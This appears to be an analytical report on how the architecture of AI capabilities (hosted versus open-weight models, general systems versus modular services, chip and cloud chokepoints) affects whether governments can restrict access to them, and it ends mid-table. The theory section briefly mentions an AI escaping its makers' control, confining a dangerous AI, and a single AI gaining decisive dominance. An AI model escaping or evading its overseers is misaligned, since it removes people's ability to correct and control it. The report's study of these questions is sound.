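# How the architecture of AI capabilities affects whether governments can restrict access to them

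## What it means to restrict access to an AI capability

Restricting access to an AI capability means preventing some people, firms or states from using something an AI system can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Governments have restricted earlier technologies by ordering inventors to keep their inventions secret, requiring export licences and refusing to sell to rivals. How well this works depends partly on how developers build a technology and how it reaches its users. A government can order an owner to cut off access if that owner controls the only way to use the capability, but no single owner can do this once thousands of firms have copied the capability into their own products and processes.

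Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received a US order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreigners from its two newest models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Late that evening, the company announced that it was disabling both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 for anyone to download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put its downloads at over 3 million a month from one website. A few months before the release, OpenAI had withdrawn a faulty update to GPT-4o, which ran on computers OpenAI controlled. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because anyone with a copy can keep using and sharing it.

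### Secrecy, access control and lock-out

A government that restricts a technology may be seeking secrecy, access control, or lock-out. Secrecy keeps others from learning that a capability exists or how to make it. Access control allows some people but not others to use a known capability. Lock-out denies a rival state or firm both the capability and any adequate substitute for a useful length of time. Lock-out is much harder to achieve than the other two because it depends on what the rival can build or buy elsewhere.

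Restricting one kind of access to an AI capability does not by itself restrict the others. A company can sell a model to hundreds of millions of people and still keep its design secret. Conversely, the existence of Google's Flamingo is public knowledge, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a model that users cannot interact with at all.

The June 2026 order achieved access control within hours, but it may not have achieved lock-out. Anthropic stated that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that had apparently alarmed the government. If Anthropic was right, a rival lost little on that task. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and its claim covered only the flaws in one demonstration, not everything the two models could do.

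Lock-out can also work without secrecy. The machines that print the finest patterns on chips are well known, but very few firms can build them. Even a perfectly kept secret doesn't lock out a rival who makes the same discovery independently.

### Training, weights and delivery

What a government would have to control depends on how AI models are made. Developers make a general-purpose model by training it on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, whenever the model makes mistakes. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Further rounds of training then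 refine the model for particular kinds of work.

Training an AI model is expensive, but it produces weights that can be stored in files. Anyone who copies those files and the code that runs them has a working model without repeating the training. Running the model, which engineers call inference, still takes chips, but far fewer than training.

With a hosted model, users send requests over the internet and the weights stay on computers the provider controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. Some arrangements fall in between, such as letting customers adapt a hosted model without receiving its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of large models, co-wrote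 the framework, so the point does not come only from opponents of open release.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the best-known account of why hosting makes control easier. A model is both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use. Structured access lets people use the tool while withholding the information. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version.

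Shevlane argues against publishing a model and holding back only the dangerous part, because know-how has no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried a similar approach with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code, which produces text. Users either found substitute code online and had a working chatbot, or had a model that could not produce replies. Information is also hard to control because the giver cannot take it back and the recipient can pass it on.

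Even when a provider hosts a model and keeps its weights private, others can copy some of its capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly spent about $10,000 to fine-tune one of its models on outputs from its reasoning model R1, excluding the far larger cost of the original training. Because distillation relies on a stronger model, it cannot by itself surpass the best existing model, but it can shorten the time others take to catch up. A provider can cap the number of requests per customer, as Shevlane suggests, but customers could still use the answers they buy as training material.

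### The layers at which a government can act

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) sorts restrictions by what they act on: models and their users, computing power, research insights, data, talent, and the non-AI materials needed to cause harm, such as the chemicals for a toxin that an AI has designed. Most restrictions on access apply at one of five layers.

| Layer | What a government must control | Who holds it | Can others copy it? |
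|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and people | Papers, conversations, job moves | Researchers in many firms, universities and countries | Yes, by reading, talking or hiring |
| Chips | Sales of new chips; resale of old ones | A few makers and equipment suppliers; many owners after sale | Not without advanced factories |
| Weights | Files on the developer's computers | The developer, or anyone at all after open release | Yes, exactly and cheaply |
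| Hosted service | Accounts and requests | The provider and its cloud company | Partly, through distillation |
| Finished products | Each product and its buyers | Very many firms | Depends on whether the product contains the weights |

The number of suppliers falls steeply toward the physical end of the AI supply chain. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in that chain, scores each layer on the same index of concentration. The scores fit the scale competition regulators use, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, so a single supplier scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers. Model usage scores about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine suppliers, and cloud computing scores 1,410, or about seven. Memory chips score 4,174, or between two and three. Packaging, the step that assembles chips into working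 units, scores 8,100, or just over one, and lithography, the printing of circuits, scores the maximum of 10,000.

Concentration by firm can be a misleading guide to whether a government can restrict access, because a government has authority over all the firms in its jurisdiction but no others. In the same study, the model layer's concentration score is only about 500 by firm but above 5,000 by country, the equivalent of fewer than two equal-sized countries. One government acting alone could therefore reach a large share of the world's models, but a large share would remain outside its control. Different governments also control different chokepoints. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, scores 9,804, and the state that dominates its refining has already shown that it is willing to restrict exports.

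Concentrated production helps governments restrict access only until the product leaves the producer's control. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, new chip production is considerably easier to track than chips that buyers already own. Model weights similarly become harder to restrict once they are released, and theft could make this happen sooner. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

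Restricting one layer also tends to move activity to another, so a restriction that looks tight at its own layer may have little effect overall. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), drawing on earlier work about controls on computing power, lists smuggling, buying chips outside the controls, and renting computing power over the internet as the likely short-term responses to restrictions on chips. In the medium term, people who cannot get the best chips have reason to use larger numbers of worse ones.

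### How an export licence works

An export control requires a government licence before anyone sends an item or technology abroad or releases it to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for goods with both civilian and military uses. Exporters look up their item on the Commerce Control List, and whether it needs a licence depends on its technical characteristics, destination, end user and end use. Most commercial products that are not on the list don't need a licence, according to the International Trade Administration, though a buyer or use that raises concerns can make one necessary. The bureau reviews licence applications with other agencies before deciding on them.

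Commerce can also bypass the public list by privately informing one company that certain dealings now require a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these "is-informed" letters as a fairly regular way to control chip sales to China, often followed by public rules.

US export controls can apply even when nothing crosses a border. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the regulation that sets the scope of these controls, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Showing someone the technology or talking to them about it can count as a release, so an engineer in California may need a licence to explain a controlled chip design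 to a visiting colleague from abroad. The Bureau's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States.

The deemed-export rule extends export controls to ideas and people, but a broad exemption removes much of that coverage. Unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on further sharing, for instance by posting them on the open internet. As written, then, the regulations can require a licence for privately held weights but not for the same weights once the developer has released them this way.

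Hosted models fit the system awkwardly for a different reason. The customer receives answers, but the software stays where it was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau held that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The June 2026 order treated such use as an export.

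### One general system, or an ingredient in many

The architecture of AI capabilities can be compared with two hypothetical extremes. In the first, a single general system supplies many capabilities from one place, so whoever controls the system controls them all. In the second, AI is an embedded input that many owners have built into many separate products and processes, as they did with electricity.

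Today, developers train a few general AI models centrally, and other firms build them into many products. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older systems that a developer built for one job, such as scoring loan applications. A single general model can help with hiring decisions, legal drafting, children's stories and computer code, and there can be several companies between its developer and the final user.

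They conclude that the model is a poor target for regulation because the risks differ so much from one use to the next. That holds for rules about how firms should use AI, but the shared model looks like a better target for a government that wants to deny access, since one order can cover every product that depends on it. The order would also affect every harmless user, and Anderljung and Hazell warn that restrictions on capabilities can reduce legitimate use more than misuse.

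Whether anyone can cut off a firm's access to a model depends largely on how the firm builds it into its products. A bank's customer-service assistant may look the same to customers whether it sends each question to a hosted model or runs on downloaded weights. In the first case, the provider can end the service at any time, however much the bank relies on it. In the second, neither the model's developer nor its distributor can stop the assistant, and fixes take effect only if the bank installs them.

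US export law already covers foreign-made products that contain controlled American components. The Bureau of Industry and Security generally does not restrict such a product when the controlled content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a short list of destinations. For some goods, including certain chipmaking equipment, it has removed the threshold, so any amount of controlled content counts. A threshold based on value suits components with a price, but it is less clear how to apply one to a model that supplies a few cents' worth of text yet accounts for most of a product's usefulness.

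### Kinds of evidence

Theory can explain what would follow if AI took one form or the other, and why a chokepoint gives its owner power, but it cannot predict which form AI will take. Historical cases show what governments achieved in practice, including the smuggling and bargaining that theory leaves out. However, there are few such cases, and historians may not know about the best-kept secrets. Many cases also involve machines or materials, which are much harder to copy than a file.

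Statistical studies of secrecy orders and export bans cover more cases and can compare restricted inventions or firms with unrestricted ones. But officials choose what to restrict, so the two groups differ from the start, and patents and trade records capture only part of what people know. Technical measurements provide more direct evidence about AI. They can show when a capability appears in models that others can obtain, which is now usually months rather than years after it appears in the leading models. This timing alone does not establish whether the followers copied the capability, distilled it or worked it out for themselves, and an average test score may obscure the one ability that a government cares about.

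The most direct evidence comes from the restrictions governments have placed on AI chips since October 2022 and on running models in 2026. These restrictions are recent, several changed within weeks or months, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the officials who imposed them and the companies that had to comply.

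## Theories of whether AI comes as one system or many services

Economists and AI theorists debated whether AI would come as one system or many services well before governments restricted AI chips in 2022. Most of them wanted to know whether a single AI could take over the world, and they wrote little about export controls or secrecy orders. Their arguments still matter for restricting access because they concern how far ahead one developer can get and how many others could supply the same capability.

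The best-known exchange took place in late 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden, runaway growth in ability.

### Hanson on lumpy innovation

Hanson calls innovation lumpy when most of its value comes in a few large pieces. A team that finds one of those pieces can jump far ahead of the others. If the value is spread over many small pieces, every team finds some and misses others, so the teams all end up fairly close together.

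Teams end up closer together when progress comes from many small improvements than when it comes from one large one. Suppose each team has an even chance of finding each of 100 equally useful improvements. A typical team finds about 50, give or take five, so the best teams are only modestly ahead of the average. If there is instead a single improvement worth as much as all 100, about half the teams find it and the rest have nothing. This calculation assumes that teams search separately. Copying would bring them closer together, while an early lead that made the next discovery easier would push them further apart.

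Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to build better tools and keeps its main improvements to itself. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave a thousand computer professionals their first look at a mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough to build useful tools, which also need thousands of small insights that usually come from a large community of builders and users.

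Hanson's evidence about research in general is weaker. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that progress is not lumpy in any academic field when measured by citations per paper. But citations only indirectly measure how much an advance improves a working system, and they miss advances that companies keep secret.

### The case for a single system that pulls away

Yudkowsky expected one system to get far ahead of the others because an AI that improves its own design also gets better at making the next improvement. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps growing only if each step triggers, on average, more than one further step. Even a slight excess over one can produce fast growth. Yudkowsky noted that a reactor's output can double in a tenth of a second when each neutron produces an average of 1.0006 successors. Extra hardware could push an AI over the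 threshold. The brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas he thought a successful AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

Rivals could keep up with a fast-improving AI if they could share its gains, but Yudkowsky thought they would find this very hard. AIs with different designs would store what they had learned in incompatible forms, so relearning something would usually be easier than importing it. Improvements to their code would not transfer either, for the same reason. He also doubted that anyone could build an AI with humanlike ability at biology research and nothing else, which he compared to an economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

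Hanson replied that academic researchers have little reason to make their systems compatible, whereas commercial developers try much harder to follow common standards. He distinguished an AI's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many smaller parts it accumulates. If AIs improve mainly by adding content, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project pulling far ahead. A runaway lead would require a long series of powerful architectural insights. Hanson thought that even 20 insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness, multiplying it about a million times in total, would be nowhere near enough.

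Both men were partly wrong. Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and developers have since got remarkably far with a similar approach. However, much of their data was human writing, and Hanson had also said that AI would need to inherit large parts of what people already know. Yudkowsky overestimated the barrier to sharing, since distillation works even when the two models have quite different internal designs.

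The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the single-system case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that an AI has a "superpower", such as hacking or technology development, only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so by definition no two agents can have the same superpower at once. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) objects that people can easily confuse a superpower with a "supercapability", an ability that is enormous by present standards. Several rivals could have the same supercapability without any of them excluding the others.

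### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. Its basic unit is a service, which is an AI system that does a limited task with limited time and resources. His main example is translation. A system might need to know a great deal of history and chemistry to translate well, but its task ends once it has returned the translated text.

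Developers can combine services to do larger jobs. A self-driving car, for instance, uses separate systems to perceive the road, plan a route and steer. Some services only coordinate others.

In Drexler's model, developing AI is itself a set of services. A translation system doesn't need to contain the systems that built it, because other services interpret what a customer wants, propose designs, test the product, monitor it in use and upgrade it. If no existing service can do a task someone needs done, the development services build one that can. Together, the services can therefore do any task, even though no single service can do them all. As AI takes over more of this development work, AI progress speeds up without any single system rewriting itself.

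Hanson liked the proposal but pointed out that it concerned a different kind of lumpiness from his own. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Tasks are lumpy when one system can do many of them much more efficiently than several systems could by dividing them up. Either kind can occur without the other. A general model could do thousands of tasks and still improve in small steps that its rivals can match. A tool that only breaks codes could come from a single discovery.

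Hanson compares lumpy tasks to the economics of large firms. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract, and to buy from others otherwise. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms, and Hanson thinks people who expect one giant AI are making a similar mistake.

### The critics of separate services

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* that end-to-end systems usually beat modular ones. Developers train an end-to-end system on a whole task, from raw input to final result, instead of dividing the work into stages. Such systems had already overtaken modular ones in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be doing the same in robotics. Shah accepted that services would come first, because modular systems tend to need less computing power,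 but he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he could not see how several services would share that work. People also use much the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services needed the same faculties, merging them would probably be more efficient.

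Peter McCluskey, whose review Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, was only mildly persuaded by Drexler. Drexler wanted people to break a goal such as curing cancer into narrower tasks that they could check. McCluskey estimated that the checks might delay a cure by hours or perhaps months compared with a single agent. He could not think of a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong reason to use the single agent, though he found the cancer example uncomfortably close. He also thought modularity mattered less in machine learning than in ordinary software, but he wondered whether people underestimate decentralised AI, as they once underestimated markets, because decentralised systems are hard to picture. Hanson replied to critics that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that much larger ones would need more.

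### What the theories imply for restriction

If one system could pull ahead of the rest within weeks, its owner would need to keep it secret only for those weeks. This inference follows closely from Hanson's description of Yudkowsky's view, in which an AI could go from unnoticed to dominant before others could see it and stop it. Hanson himself expected secrets to leak, and concluded that leaks and shared standards would keep AI developers closer together. His view also implies, though he did not say so, that each secret would protect only a small part of a developer's lead. Drexler thought AI research would be too widely distributed for most of the world's AI capability to be inside any one "box". He was discussing how to confine a dangerous AI, so applying the point to state secrecy extends his argument.

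A single system seems ideal for access control if its owner can control it, because the owner could then refuse anyone. Yudkowsky, however, feared that a badly designed system would escape its makers' control. If Hanson is right, a customer refused by one supplier can probably find another that is nearly as good. Those conclusions about access are this report's inferences, but Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, drew one about Drexler's services directly. In the comments on Shah's summary, Dai warned that it would be hard to limit access to the lower-level services from which people build more powerful ones. Shah agreed and said he didn't think anyone disputed it.

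Bostrom's superpower is an extreme form of lock-out, so the single-system theorists stated this implication of their view outright. Hanson argued that an AI firm would struggle to get far ahead of its competitors. Applied to states, this suggests that lock-out would be brief. However, he lists legal barriers to sharing standards, information or inputs among the things that affect the gap between competitors. An export control is one such barrier, so by his reasoning it could widen a gap that would otherwise stay small.

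Lock-out would also be harder under Drexler's model, because a rival that could not buy a particular tool could use its own development services to build a substitute. To lock that rival out, a government would have to deny it the development services or the computing power they run on. This is an inference too, though Drexler did expect access to large-scale computing to be critical for competitive AI development.

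### A worked example: finding and exploiting software flaws

A general model might be able to both find an unknown flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. If three companies each host such a model, a government that wants to deny a customer this ability has to get all three to refuse, and it needs another government's help if one of them is abroad. If the companies cannot reliably block this one use, the customer also loses translation, drafting and everything else the models do.

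Now suppose the job takes a chain of specialised tools. The first flags suspicious code, the second tests whether a suspected flaw is real, and the third writes the attack. Six firms sell the first tool, two sell the second and five sell the third. The chain fails without the second tool, so the government needs only two of the 13 firms to refuse, one fewer than with the general models.

Separate services can therefore be easier to restrict than a general system, if one necessary stage has fewer suppliers than there are adequate general models. This advantage may not last, because a third firm could start selling a testing tool, or the customer could build one. It disappears if either existing supplier has released its tool for anyone to download. Restricting the testing tool also has a drawback, since ordinary software companies would want it to check their own products.

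### General systems with several owners

By 2026, general models had taken over much of the work once done by narrow systems, so Shah and Ngo were largely right. People now use general models even for translation, Drexler's main example of a separate service. But Drexler's model still describes part of the industry, because companies adapt general models to particular jobs and connect them to other software.

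This merging of tasks has not given AI a single owner. The concentration scores given earlier show that several suppliers share the market for model usage. The United States and China both have strong developers, and the best downloadable models are months behind the leaders. In Hanson's terms, tasks have proved lumpy, but innovation has not been lumpy enough for one company to pull far ahead of the others.

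The generality of AI systems has to be judged separately from the number of companies that own them. Drexler made a similar point in 2019, describing the centralisation of organisations and the structure of AI tasks as "only loosely coupled". One company could own every service in his model, or several companies could each own a system that does everything. The most advanced lithography machines do only one job, but a government can cut off any buyer with an order to the machines' only supplier. The two models that Anthropic disabled in June 2026 could do many jobs, but their users could still switch to OpenAI.

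The fact that today's developers are close in capability does not refute Yudkowsky, because he expected the sharpest break when an AI could do AI research as well as its designers. Drexler also thought that wide gaps could open between competitors if progress accelerated steeply and depended on a company's private tools. Developers already use their models to help build the next ones. Whether the leader pulls away will depend on how much better its tools are than its rivals' and how quickly the methods behind them spread.

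## Economic models of general purpose technologies and chokepoints

A general purpose technology is one that firms across the economy use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam engines, electricity and computers are the usual examples, and several leading economists have added AI. Hanson and Drexler argued mainly about who would supply AI, but economists who study general purpose technologies pay as much attention to the users, because these technologies improve partly through what users do with them.

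### How suppliers and users spur each other on

*General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) identifies three features of these technologies. Many sectors buy them as an input, they can keep improving, and improvements in them make the buyers' own research more productive. The paper calls this last feature innovational complementarity.

Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the horsepower in American factories at the start of the twentieth century and more than 80 per cent by 1930. They made power cheaper and also let owners rearrange their factories. A steam engine drove machines through belts and shafts, so owners had to group the machines close to it. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange the factory around the flow of work. They had to design the new layouts themselves, which became worthwhile as motors got cheaper and better.

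In the model, each sector decides how far to develop its own technology, T, given the quality z and the price w of the general purpose technology. It chooses the T that maximises

π(w, z, T) − C(T)

where π is the sector's payoff before research costs and C(T) is the cost of the research. Innovational complementarity means that a rise in z increases the payoff from raising T a little further, so users respond to a better technology by doing more research of their own. More advanced users then buy more of the technology, which makes it profitable for the supplier to raise z again. Better quality also attracts sectors that had not found the technology worth buying.

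The same feedback loop can lower both the supplier's quality and its users' technology when a government restricts sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sector's technology level is 1 plus half the supplier's quality, and that the supplier's quality is 2 plus 0.05 for every unit of technology across all its users. With 20 sectors buying, quality settles at 6 and each sector's technology at 4. If a government bars ten of the sectors, quality settles at about 3.3, and technology in the ten sectors that kept their access falls by a third, to about 2.7. Barring only two sectors would lower quality by about 12 per cent.

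Bresnahan and Trajtenberg did not write about export controls, and the size of this effect in practice depends on the barred buyers' share of the supplier's market. AI developers also fund research with investors' money, which could reduce the effect for a while. But the model shows why a restriction can cause losses beyond the supplier's lost sales, including inventions that the barred users would have made and improvements that everyone else would have enjoyed.

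Even without restrictions, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect "too little, too late" innovation when suppliers and users deal with each other only by buying and selling. A price above the cost of production discourages users from inventing, but a price equal to that cost leaves the supplier no money for research. Each sector would also gain if the others invented more, but has little reason to pay them to do so. A restriction would therefore add to an existing shortfall in innovation. The model doesn't show how large the total loss would be, because it covers one technology and its users, not the whole economy.

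### Why many users look for substitutes

A firm that loses access to a general purpose technology also loses much of the value of what it has built around that technology, so the firms that have adapted most have the strongest reason to find a replacement. There are also many such firms, and they can share the cost of developing a substitute, most of which is the same however many people use it. If a substitute costs 100 to develop, a single sector that loses 10 from a restriction will not pay for it, but twenty such sectors lose 200 in total and could pay for it together.

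Firms that have been shut out would have to act together to develop a substitute, but each would prefer the others to pay. The same problem holds back the original technology, and a large buyer can solve it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe how the US Defense Department helped the microelectronics industry in the 1950s and 1960s by promising to buy components more advanced than firms could then make, and by paying well for them. Demand from the Bell telephone system and IBM also drove fundamental advances. A government whose firms have been shut out could do the same for a substitute.

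Germany needed nitrates for explosives in the First World War, and Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply. A British naval blockade stopped the imports, but Germany had developed synthetic nitrogen as a substitute. Ding and Dafoe (2020) note in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* that Germany might have lost the war much earlier without it.

### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries gain more from spreading a general purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it first. In an interview for The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he said that no country could monopolise innovation in a field as broad as electricity or AI. In his view, countries differ in how many ordinary engineers can adapt the technology to particular industries.

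Ding draws on three historical rivalries. France made many of the major breakthroughs of the First Industrial Revolution, but Britain had more people with a working knowledge of applied mechanics. Between 1870 and 1913 the United States sent its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates, yet pulled ahead because it trained more mechanical engineers. Japan led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s and, by Ding's account, at one point came within 5 per cent of American productivity. It then fell short because it did not adopt computers as widely, especially in services.

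If Ding is right, keeping a rival a few months behind the best AI model brings little lasting advantage unless firms at home use their better models more widely. However, the cases compare countries that all had the technology (France had steam engines and Japan had computers), so they cannot show what happens when one country denies another access. With only three cases, it is also hard to rule out other explanations, such as Japan's wider economic troubles.

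Ding expects AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did. He acknowledges the argument that AI might speed up its own development, but thinks companies would still need time to reorganise their work and would still need people to oversee the systems. If development sped up enough, an early lead would be worth more than it was in any of the cases he studied.

*Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure* (Ding, 2022) points out that a firm developing general AI methods lacks the data and skills to adapt them to every industry, so it has to share information with firms that have what it lacks. In Ding's account, a maker of aircraft or specialised chip components has less to gain from sharing and more to lose from leaks. A government that applies the same secrecy rules to both kinds of firm may protect the aircraft maker while slowing the spread of AI at home.

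Openness also limits what a supplier can later withhold. In August 2020 the American software company Docker barred firms on a US government blacklist, including some Chinese technology companies, from some of its services. Many leading Chinese firms used its tools for packaging and running software, and some Chinese reports predicted serious disruption. China's main open-source community replied that most developers used Docker's open-source version, which the change did not affect.

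### What makes a technology strategic

Governments often justify restrictions by calling a technology strategic. Ding and Dafoe tried to give the word a definite meaning with a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the technology's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those making the decision, so firms or individual military branches, left to themselves, will not handle the technology in the country's best interest. Nationalization here means the extent to which the externality helps or harms one country relative to its rivals, not state ownership.

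Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a technology that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns matter greatly to an army, but most countries can easily make or buy them. Published basic science greatly benefits people other than its authors, but rivals can read it too.

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways a technology can qualify as strategic. Aircraft engines have a cumulative logic because experience and high research costs keep newcomers out. Railways and electricity have an infrastructure logic because they raise productivity in many other industries. Wartime nitrates had a dependency logic because there were few suppliers and few substitutes, and an enemy could cut off the supply.

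All three logics apply to AI to some degree, but Ding and Dafoe consider infrastructure the most important and think that dependency has received too much attention. Acting on one logic can damage a country's position under another. When they wrote, American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment. Blocking sales to China would exploit China's dependence, but it could also give revenue and experience to European and Japanese competitors.

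The formula helps a government decide which technologies deserve its attention, but a technology can score highly and still be very hard to restrict. General purpose technologies have both peaceful and military uses, and Dafoe argues in *AI Governance* that arms control is especially difficult when the two are hard to separate.

### How control shifts as a technology matures

A government's power over a technology also changes over time. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung 2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis, traces the state, firms and researchers through three phases in the life of a strategic general purpose technology.

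In the first phase, emergence and promise, the state pays for most research, done in academic and government laboratories, because private investors find it too uncertain. Commercialisation and proliferation follow once the economic value becomes clear. Private investors enter, start-ups multiply, supply chains spread across borders and more countries develop the technology themselves. The state becomes more interested in military uses as its share of funding and expertise shrinks.

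Leung calls the third phase consolidation and contestation. A few large firms come to dominate, and tension between them and the state grows, often after a well-publicised failure or misuse. By then firms have most of the money and technical ability. Researchers, who mattered most when the field depended on basic discoveries, have lost influence. The state still has the power to make law, which neither firms nor researchers can match.

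Restriction might therefore be easiest at the beginning and end of the life cycle. At the beginning, the state funds the few laboratories involved, although it may not yet know what they have. In the middle, it has to deal with many firms. By the end, it can again give orders to a few large companies, but much of the knowledge will have spread abroad.

Leung tested the model on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. The test was not very strict, because she built the model partly from "general intuition" and refined it as she studied the cases. Her forecasts about AI are more impressive. In 2019, when many people thought AI companies were too powerful to regulate, she predicted that the state would tighten control over them with tools such as export controls. The chip restrictions of 2022 and the order to Anthropic in June 2026 both fit that prediction.

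### Hubs that everyone uses

Ding's argument suggests that widely used technologies escape control. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the networks that carry money and information. New members tend to join where most others already are, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A state with authority over a hub can use it to watch others (the "panopticon effect") or shut them out (the "chokepoint effect").

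Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT to hand over records so that it could trace terrorist money. SWIFT found it especially hard to refuse because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, partly under American pressure, barred SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and SWIFT cut them off from the main channel for international payments.

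Farrell and Newman argue that to control a hub, a state needs to have it on its territory and to have laws and institutions that let it compel the hub's owner. The United States had the internet's central companies and data centres, but it used them far more for surveillance than to deny others access. It had committed to keeping online business largely free of government control, and it benefited from the worldwide reach of American firms.

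Hosted AI models only partly resemble SWIFT. A bank cannot easily leave SWIFT by itself, because the banks it deals with would still use it. A company can change AI supplier without waiting for anyone else, though it may have to test and adjust its products. Farrell and Newman's argument excludes markets with many suppliers and no need for a shared network. AI models have fewer suppliers than most commodities, but each supplier is a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT because customers can switch one at a time. The only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines is a much stronger chokepoint.

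Surveillance and denial can also conflict. A government that can obtain a provider's records could learn what foreign customers ask a hosted model to do. If it cuts those customers off, they may instead run a downloaded model on their own computers, and the provider would have no record of their requests.

Countries that fear another country's control of a network hub look for ways around it. Germany developed wireless in response to Britain's control of undersea telegraph cables, and in 2018 its foreign minister, Heiko Maas, called for European payment channels independent of the United States. Europeans are now looking for alternatives to American AI in much the same way. Farrell and Newman doubted that such efforts would succeed quickly, since many users would have to move to a new network together.

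### How wide use and central supply can coexist

A technology can have many users but few suppliers. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has many user sectors and, for simplicity, a single supplier. AI has a milder version of this pattern. Training a leading model costs far more than serving one more customer, so a few developers can supply very many firms.

Central supply gives a government lasting control only if users must keep returning to the supplier. Ding and Dafoe distinguish goods that a country must keep buying, such as oil, from technologies it does not need to buy repeatedly, such as nuclear weapons. A hosted model is like oil because users need continued access to the supplier, whereas they have to obtain an open-weight model only once.

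So a technology can spread through the whole economy, as Ding expects, and still depend on a hub of the kind Farrell and Newman describe.

### A worked illustration

A simple formula brings these considerations together:

net value of a restriction = (1 − s)H − B − E

H is the harm that the restriction would prevent if no substitute existed. The targets recover a share s of the capability through substitutes, so the restriction prevents only (1 − s)H. B is the benefit that legitimate users lose, and E is the cost of enforcement. The numbers below are invented, and all but s are in the same arbitrary units.

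| | Specialised tool with few substitutes | General model with many substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented without substitutes (H) | 100 | 100 |
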